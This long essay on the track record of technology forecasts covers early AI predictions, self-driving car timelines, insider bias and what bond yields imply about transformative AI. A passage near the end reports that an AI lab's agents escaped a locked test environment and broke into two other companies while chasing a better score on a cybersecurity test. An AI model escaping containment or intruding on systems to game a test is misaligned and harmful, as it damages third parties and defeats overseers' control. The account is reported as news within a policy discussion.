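| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled an algebra problem from the 1930s in 1996; AI systems had proved far more important theorems by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; in the 1990s some listeners took a program's compositions for Bach |
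| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | Has not happened |

Simon and Newell had some reason to be confident. Their Logic Theorist program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. They also had a theory of why it worked. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, they had concluded by 1955 that a computer's strings of bits could represent features of the real world as well as numbers. If thinking consists of manipulating such symbols by rules, a program that finds proofs is already doing some thinking.

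Their chess prediction was based on less evidence. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1958 Newell, Simon and a colleague described their own chess program, which was not yet fully debugged, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked these claims in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before the deadline. The chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and he found that no program could yet play even at amateur level. He also looked into a geometry program's proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. A leading scientist had written that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

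People who knew the task well could sometimes see how much work remained. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read the articles on the chess program and laughed at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess". This is a later recollection, but it suggests asking experts in the task as well as experts in the machine.

### The first-step fallacy

Machine translation went through the same cycle with more money. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, explained why a finished system had seemed "just around the corner". Researchers had quickly solved many problems, but these were the simplest, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed". One of them was choosing the right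 meaning of a word from its context, and a larger dictionary does not make that easier.

Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the first-step fallacy, the belief that a limited early success shows that the same approach will reach the goal. In 1965 Dreyfus had objected to two AI researchers who defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Bar-Hillel also fell into this fallacy. In 1959 he reported an estimate that a machine able to read varied print reliably was five years away, and Dreyfus noted that the five years had passed without one.

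Generalising from an early demonstration is sometimes sound. Goddard's rocket of 1926 barely left the ground, but engineers could use the rocket equation to work out what a larger one would need. A demonstration is good evidence about the whole task if the cases it covers resemble the remaining ones and the builders know how the difficulty grows with the size of the task.

The number of move sequences a chess program must examine grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking one move ahead for each side means examining 30², or 900, sequences. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 810,000, and three means 729 million. A program that beats a beginner by looking slightly ahead therefore does only a tiny fraction of the calculation that the same method needs against a master.

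A demonstration that leaves out the hard part has only a modest likelihood ratio, since many technologies that failed had one too.

### New deadlines, Lighthill and the Fifth Generation

Simon made a larger claim in a 1965 book, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him, so the 1967 statement is fairer to judge him by.

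In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found useful work in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought that attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots had failed. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that chess programs also face, and argued that programs did well only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. British funding for AI then shrank to a few universities.

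Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a much bigger effort in 1982, the ten-year Fifth Generation project. The planners wanted computers that could converse, interpret pictures and reason from stored knowledge. They hoped for translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. They intended to express knowledge as logical statements and build machines with many processors to draw conclusions from those statements at great speed.

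The project cost about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. Its engineers built parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and a programming language and operating system for them. The project also trained a generation of Japanese researchers. But the machines did not converse or translate as planned, and companies preferred ordinary computers, which had become fast and cheap. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. The machines were fast at logical inference, the measure the planners had chosen. Small logic programs had worked because their programmers could write down everything relevant, but the planned applications needed everyday knowledge that faster inference could not supply.

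### Critics who mistook a delay for a limit

Dreyfus was right about the pace of AI in 1965 because he compared what researchers had promised with what their programs did, but he was wrong about what digital computers could ever do. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and judged one of them impossible to program. That area included translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns. He thought that games such as chess and go, and proofs in the harder parts of mathematics, could be programmed only to a small extent, and that real progress would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

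Dreyfus argued that people playing chess notice promising parts of the board without searching for them, whereas a program must search, and the search grows exponentially as it looks further ahead. He concluded that a difference of degree became in practice a difference in kind. But computing power was growing exponentially too, and Moore had published his forecast about chips eight months earlier. If speed doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty, enough for an exhaustive search to look about one move further ahead for each side. Programmers also learned to skip moves that could not affect the result. Deep Blue won with the method Dreyfus thought hopeless, examining some 200 million positions a second.

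He had a stronger case about language. Programs that relied on handwritten rules never translated well. The systems that now translate well came after the revival of neural networks and learn from examples. They resemble the flexible pattern-matching he thought necessary more than they resemble the Logic Theorist. But they run on digital computers, so his conclusion was still wrong.

AI researchers enjoyed pointing out Dreyfus's errors. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, singled out his claim that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. A robot at Bell Labs was playing by the late 1980s. Dreyfus also lost to an MIT chess program in 1967. His opponents' predicted dates were still wrong. For planning purposes, Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to the 1970s but a worse one to the 2020s.

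Three of Simon and Newell's four predictions have come true, though the chess prediction did so thirty years late. The larger forecasts are now partly true. AI systems translate, converse, write software and prove theorems that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Simon's forecast for 1985 remains unmet more than forty years later, because AI systems do not do every kind of work and robots still cannot replace most plumbers or nurses. Minsky allowed a "generation", and two have now passed. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) judged the world still "some distance" from the future Simon and Newell had predicted, and AI has covered much of that distance in the six years since.

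### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

These famous forecasts are a hand-picked sample. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to judge AI forecasters in general by examining a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked just like those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

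The comparison of experts with non-experts is invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public data did not divide the forecasters into the two groups. Whether the experts did better remains an open question.

The collection also had a selection problem, because people who publish a date for AI are probably more excited about it than their colleagues. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The typical computer scientist of the 1970s was thus much more cautious than Minsky, and closer to the truth. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have given the whole survey the same weight as one enthusiast's guess.

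The disagreement between predictions is better evidence. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction, notes that the predictions differ by a century or so, so many of them must be wrong, though the whole distribution might still be informative. It adds that old and new predictions look broadly alike, a weak sign that forecasters were not learning much from events. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), used case studies to argue that experts were generally overconfident and that all such forecasts needed wider ranges.

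### Promises of self-driving cars

Self-driving car developers also generalised from early demonstrations, this time with companies' money at stake and predicted dates close enough to check. In 2007, six teams' cars completed a course through mock city streets on a closed air base. Google started its project in 2009, and within about two years its cars had driven ten chosen 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. Executives soon began announcing dates by which they expected self-driving cars to be ready.

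| Promise made | Who | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people using self-driving cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models ready by 2020 | Nissan had none on sale |
| August 2016 | Ford | Robotaxis without steering wheels in service in 2021 | Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022 |
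| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip took place by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
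| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Selecting failures is less of a problem here than it was with Ord's examples. Waymo's service of October 2020 was the first of its kind open to the public, so any company that promised one by an earlier date must have missed its deadline.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks began publishing dated predictions in 2018 in response to such claims. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) recalls people fearing that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear. Many readers had thought his forecasts very pessimistic, but they turned out slightly too optimistic overall.

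By January 2024 the sceptics seemed to have been right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) described them as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, and quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be near. That winter did not come, and Waymo kept expanding. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for Waymo's ten largest local fleets, which add up to at least 3,600 cars.

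Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. 刘 (2026), in *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现*, reports that Pony.ai has 2,768 robotaxis and WeRide more than 2,300. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that Baidu's service had reached 30 cities by October, including some where it was only testing, and that its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter. The combined fleet of Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide is less than 1% of the size of the million-car fleet that Musk promised for 2020.

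The business is still unproven. Pony.ai told investors that its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen earn more than they cost to run, including depreciation and remote staff, but its research spending for the quarter exceeded its revenue. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million.

The product has also changed. Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self-driving" originally meant a car, perhaps the family's own, that needed no driver, on board or remote. Today it usually means a taxi service in which people remotely help cars that get stuck. Brooks counts this against the original promises. A commenter in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* calls that "rules lawyering" because the help is so rare. The commenter is right from the passenger's point of view, but forecasts of a car that could drive its owner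 anywhere have not yet come true.

### Why the last few situations took so long

Google's ten routes show that a successful drive can reveal little about a car's reliability. Suppose a car needs help on average once every 100 miles. It then has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-mile route unaided. If a team can retry each route until the car succeeds, it needs only about 27 attempts on average to complete all ten, even though the car would still be unsafe without supervision.

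Self-driving cars get harder to improve as they get better, because each remaining problem is rare. A car might handle every common situation but still fail in 1,000 unusual ones, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If each of these occurs once in a million miles, the car will fail once every 1,000 miles on average. In a 20-mile demonstration, it has a 98% chance of meeting none of them. To reach 10,000 miles between failures, engineers must solve 900 of the 1,000, and a test car will meet each one only once in a million miles.

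Proving safety takes even longer. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had passed 300 million miles in total by October 2026.

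Some rare situations also affect many cars at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm this. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo had found the confirmation step adequate in smaller power cuts, when it also had fewer cars.

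### What outsiders could have measured

Outsiders had better data on self-driving cars than Simon's audience had on AI, because California required companies testing the cars to report their disengagements. These were occasions when the software stopped driving or the test driver took over. Google's first report, which covered the period up to November 2015, showed one about every 1,200 miles. The distance rose to about 5,100 miles in 2016 and 30,000 in 2020.

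Google also calculated that in 13 of the early incidents the car would have hit something if the driver had not stepped in, which is one every 33,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many small collisions go unreported, but anyone who made it in early 2016 had reason to doubt a coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017. The steady improvement was also a reason not to dismiss the technology.

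Miles per disengagement was a flawed measure, and it became less reliable once companies wanted to look good on it. Each company had some freedom to decide what counted as a disengagement, and it could improve its figure by testing on easier roads. The commenter in calvinfo's thread gives about 10,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2024, a third of its 2020 figure, and 28,000 for its much smaller rival Zoox. Yet by 2024 Waymo was running a far larger driverless service than in 2020.

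The rate of remote help is now a more informative measure. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these services make money. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses regulators' data for the third quarter of 2026 to count 161,824 stops at which Waymo's staff helped a car in California, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter. Collisions, including the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. The cars were becoming safer without needing less help, so a forecaster who followed only one of these rates would have been misled about the other.

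## Why insiders stay convinced and markets and governments respond late

The companies that promised self-driving cars by 2020 saw their own test results before any outsider did, and they still announced dates they could not meet. Insiders can forecast badly despite having better information, partly because of who becomes an insider and what insiders gain by sounding sure. Outsiders have good reasons to ignore most small groups of believers, but for the same reasons they also ignore the few that are right.

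### How a field comes to agree

People often join a field because they already believe in it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 computer scientists think a certain machine will soon be built. If half of those believers go to work on it and only 1% of the others do, the new field has 250 believers and 95 doubters. A survey would find that 72% of the field is convinced, compared with 5% of the profession, even though nobody has learned anything new about the machine. People who lose faith also tend to leave, which raises the field's percentage further.

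Agreement is also weaker evidence when everyone got the idea from the same source. Many believers in space colonies relied on O'Neill's calculations, and many believers in molecular manufacturing relied on Drexler's. If Drexler made a mistake about chemistry, a hundred readers who trusted him made it too, so their opinions may carry only as much weight as two or three independent ones. The uranium measurements at Birmingham and Liverpool were stronger evidence than any number of endorsements of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, because either set of measurements could have contradicted it.

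Competition for money favours optimists even when nobody lies. Suppose five teams honestly estimate that a project will take 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 years, and the correct figure is 10. A funder in a hurry picks the team that said 6, and the public hears "six years". The other teams then have a reason to promise a shorter timeline in their next proposal.

Insiders often stake their careers and savings on what they say. In Macro Musings' *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars and choosing their careers based on the belief that AI will soon bring something like another Industrial Revolution. This is good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, since the people who built General Magic and the virtual reality companies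 of the 1980s were sincere too. Shareholders can also make money without being right about when a technology will arrive, as Palmer Luckey's early sale of Oculus showed.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. His best-known example is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts, knowing how many assumptions had gone into them. People one step away, who were committed to missiles and used the figures without producing them, had the fewest doubts. Uncertainty was higher again among people who opposed the whole programme or preferred another weapon. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

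His evidence came from interviews with people who worked on missile guidance and from the public quarrel over missile tests. American forces fired test missiles over the ocean, not along the routes they would take in a nuclear war, so the tests gave only indirect evidence of wartime accuracy. How much doubt people expressed about that accuracy depended partly on which policy they wanted. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, used the uncertainty to argue against relying on missiles. Others used it to argue for keeping manned bombers, cancelling a new missile, or building larger warheads that would not need to land so close.

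MacKenzie's curve is a schematic picture suggested by several pieces of research, so forecasters can't use it to correct a forecast by a set amount. Histories of invention give it some support. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, reports that experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody made it work. Scientists on the Manhattan Project gave widely varying estimates of the first bomb's power, and some expected it to fail. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

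But producers are not always cautious. Simon and Newell had written the Logic Theorist themselves, and they were as sure about the next ten years as any enthusiast. Frisch and Peierls had never built a separation plant and were too confident about its cost. People who produce the knowledge behind one step may only be users of the knowledge needed for the next.

Where people in AI belong on this curve is a matter of interpretation. Researchers who train and test models see failures that the public never hears about, so they should have a producer's doubts. Company leaders who rely on the researchers' results, and enthusiasts who work with the models all day, look more like MacKenzie's committed users. Academics who favour a different approach, and people who distrust the companies, would be on the far side of the curve. But some leaders are former researchers, and researchers who measure a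 model's abilities usually rely on economists for theories about growth. When judging a forecast, it may help more to know which part of it the speaker has worked on than how senior the speaker is.

### Good reasons for ignoring believers

In the imaginary world of 1,000 technologies described earlier, 230 had a convinced group and 40 of those groups were right. An official who ignored them all would be right 190 times out of 230, with no effort. But the other 40 would include any technology as important as the atomic bomb. Checking every claim briefly, then taking a longer look at those that pass, would take more work than ignoring them all, but that burden would be far smaller than the harm from missing a bomb.

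Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes making this mistake. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist, attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to spend their money and careers, and was surprised that most conversations were about the dangers of AI. Matthews then wrote that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was being distracted by a technology that did not exist. Eleven years later, Matthews says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that this dismissal was an error. Chris Olah, who attended the conference, later co-founded Anthropic.

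Matthews had reasoned that if AI were so important, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing for it. This is a sensible rule when those institutions have looked into the question. If each is waiting for the others to react, their silence is no evidence that AI is unimportant, just as the silence of German physicists was weak evidence about the bomb. Matthews's change of mind is also limited evidence, because it concerns one community that turned out to be right, and Matthews now works for an organisation that was already concerned about AI in 2015. The essay itself mentions the Extropians as futurists whose speculation went badly wrong.

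Outsiders who do look at a new technology often find that it hardly works. Korzekwa lists several poor first versions. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few dozen words and failed for good after three weeks. Inventors pursuing a milestone improve the one thing it requires and neglect everything else. The plane that made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, had the range to reach Ireland but crash-landed there.

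A technology can improve very fast after a poor first version. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for over 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Korzekwa warns that the patterns are impressions rather than the result of a rigorous count, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. The examples are also all technologies that eventually worked. Plenty of failed technologies had useless first versions too, so a poor prototype is weak evidence either way, and the rate of improvement afterwards is more informative.

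Secrecy can keep outsiders from seeing that improvement, as it did with uranium research. In AI, the people with the best evidence now also have the strongest reasons not to share it, whether they are concerned about harm or profit. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts how OpenAI published the code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of its first language model, but kept those of GPT-3 and later models secret. OpenAI said that powerful models could do harm, but some observers noticed that the secrecy began when the models became worth money.

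### Why a correct belief is hard to sell

Someone who thinks the world is underrating a technology can bet on it, and if enough people do, prices will reflect what they know. But even a correct bet can lose money if other investors take too long to agree. Suppose a bet costs 4% a year to hold and pays 60% when they do. It makes money only if that happens within 15 years. A fund manager whose clients leave after two bad years can't wait that long, and neither can a start-up that runs out of cash.

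In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that one price should nevertheless reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That price is the long-term real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. Their argument starts from a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance of dying before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

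Fear of extinction should also push rates up. Someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will die out within a year sees only a 50% chance of having to repay a one-year loan, so they should want to borrow at any rate below 100%. Since expecting either abundance or disaster should raise rates, a low rate should mean that investors expect neither.

Chow and colleagues then put forecasts of AI's arrival into a fuller version of the formula. They assumed that growth would jump to 30% a year if the AI was safe, and that there was a 15% chance it would instead end the human race. Without AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. The forecasts add to that figure as follows:

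| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The American real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that investors firmly rejected the shortest forecasts for transformative AI. If the investors were wrong, anyone who bet on rising rates could share in gains of at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. But the test can't detect more moderate beliefs. Real rates rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mostly to inflation, war and central banks. If investors saw a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the effect on rates would be too small to distinguish from movements of that size.

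### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues support the formula with data from four countries, where higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. They admit that the data cover only a few decades, use overlapping periods, and don't show what caused what. The evidence about extinction is more indirect. People who learn earlier that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people are investing less in a future they may not have, but someone who fears human extinction might still save in case humanity survives.

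A more damaging objection is that the gains may go to a few people. Chow and colleagues had replied that the rich own most assets, so their wish to spend early would still raise rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which rates fall instead. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the return on safe lending falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If Maresca is right, low interest rates don't show that investors doubt the technology.

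Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. Someone who expects twice as much of today's goods may save less, but someone who expects a treatment that adds thirty healthy years may save more to buy it. People who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may also save more.

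Officials also disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 2026 that AI would raise the economy's normal real interest rate, and had already raised his estimate of it slightly. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argues that AI lowers costs and so leaves room for lower rates.

### Bond yields around AI releases

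Long-term rates have risen a good deal since the argument first appeared. The real rate at an August auction of 30-year inflation-protected US bonds was the highest since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). Someone who bet on rising rates at the end of 2022, using bonds whose price falls about 20% for each percentage-point rise in rates, would have gained roughly 27% before the cost of holding the bet.

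That gain would not show that investors had come round to the AI forecasts. The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026). If AI had been keeping up the rates investors expected in the distant future, those rates should have fallen when AI shares dropped sharply in the first week of November, but they did not. One of his readers replied that share prices are a poor guide to how much AI companies borrow, and that heavy borrowing for data centres can raise interest rates whether or not the data centres change the world. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) describes another influence on rates. In October, investors frightened by falling AI shares rushed into government bonds, which pushed rates down.

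A more careful method is to measure how bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model. They added up the daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. They started early because some outsiders try new models before the public does. To test whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times using random dates from the same years.

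Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With a window of 30 days on each side, the figure rises to 13%, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected general AI sooner than before.

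This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty such releases would lower it by about 1.5 points, which is implausible for an economy that grows by 2 or 3% a year. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. AI may enrich people who save most of their income and buy safe bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

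Björkegren repeated an earlier version of the test with 47 models, including 23 open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the releases of closed models and rose by about as much around the releases of open ones, so there was almost no effect overall. Both kinds of model use similar technology, so investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about how soon it becomes powerful. The release dates may also have coincided with other news.

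In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked what had raised the normal real interest rate by about one percentage point since 2020. Their four estimates of that rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over three-day windows around AI releases, so AI news can't explain the rise. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of it, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their result agrees with Andrews and Farboodi's, but it is not an independent confirmation because they drew on the same research for their release dates.

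These tests suggest that investors react to AI, but don't show what they expect from it. They also weaken the original argument, because if good news about AI can lower long-term yields, a low yield doesn't show that investors doubt AI's potential. Halperin still thinks that rates would be far higher if investors shared the expectations common in San Francisco. In March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he called the comparison a "simple gut check" that rules out explosive growth soon but can't distinguish 5% growth from 3%. Even this limited check depends on rejecting models like Maresca's.

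### What AI share prices imply

Investors in AI companies look much more optimistic than bond buyers, but the two groups may not disagree. If the owners of a $1 trillion company want a 5% annual return, it needs steady profits of $50 billion a year, less than 0.2% of US GDP. Several companies could justify such valuations by selling useful software, without changing the economy's growth rate. Halperin considers a boom like that of the late 1990s quite plausible, with AI companies earning a great deal while economic growth stays far below 30%.

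Share prices depend on more than expected profits. Shares would be worthless after human extinction, so a high price can show that investors expect profits if they survive, but not whether they consider AI safe or dangerous. Chow and colleagues add that even safe and transformative AI could lower share prices, because if interest rates rise, profits many years away are worth less today. In Maresca's model, investors demand such a large extra return on shares that prices could also fall.

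The price falls of late 2026 were no clearer as a signal. Robin Brooks attributes the November fall to worries about tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres after the midterm elections. Such worries can lower a company's share price even while its technology improves exactly as its engineers predicted.

Spending may be more informative than share prices, because companies have to commit money to buildings and chips. Wachter and Wachter used the AI spending of large American technology firms, together with industry forecasts, to estimate the growth that would justify it, which was about 7% a year in the long run, with substantial risk. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a point, which is too little to distinguish from the other changes since 2022. So heavy AI investment and unremarkable bond yields can both be consistent with a belief in very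 fast growth. But the calculation assumes that companies are investing sensibly, and railway and telecoms companies have built too much before.

### The July 2026 letter

Governments had taken some notice of insiders' warnings before 2026. In 2023 the Biden administration asked AI companies to protect their model weights, and in 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Neither step gave officials a way to slow the technology down.

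On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies urged the US government, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

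OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the speed of AI development "may be so high" at some point that the world will need to pace it. OpenAI builds the models, so its "may" fits MacKenzie's picture of uncertain producers, but the word could also reflect legal caution.

The timing reflected an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training as a result. The prisoner's dilemma in the title is the reason for appealing to a government. A company that slows down alone loses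 ground to its rivals, so each may keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to propose a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Strict rules cost a large company a small share of its revenue and may shut out a small rival. Warnings about powerful AI also serve as advertising for the companies that sell it.

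The companies' behaviour gives this charge some support. Willison notes that Anthropic, in a statement on open-weight models published shortly before the letter, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic cited national security and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but a crackdown on distillation would also protect its sales.

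The best reply to the charge that these warnings are self-interested is that the people Matthews met in 2015 were already worried about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded, when there was no market share to defend. Self-interest can't explain why they first held those beliefs, though it may well affect which remedies they now recommend. A government can therefore take the warnings seriously and still draft its own rules.

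Officials can also check specific claims without deciding what motivates the company making them. If OpenAI reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators can compare the two companies' records. They have no comparable evidence to inspect for a claim that AI will need to be slowed down within two years, so that is the kind of claim where officials should have the most reason to doubt a company because of its interests.

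## What counting old technology forecasts shows

Officials who can't check a claim directly can ask how often similar claims have come true. To find out, a few researchers have scored every forecast on an old list, including the forgotten ones. This removes much of the hindsight selection, but the scores range from zero to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the scoring rules.

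### Three lists and three rules

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had experts judge the whole list, and Muehlhauser (2016) reviews the result in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored technology forecasts that named a year. Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions from the 1990s about the equipment of ground forces in 2020 in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*.

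| Study | Sample | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | Eight judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 forecasts | Up to 10 years | It happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Same study | 11 years or more | Same rule | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements | 20–30 years | Tested, on sale or in use anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

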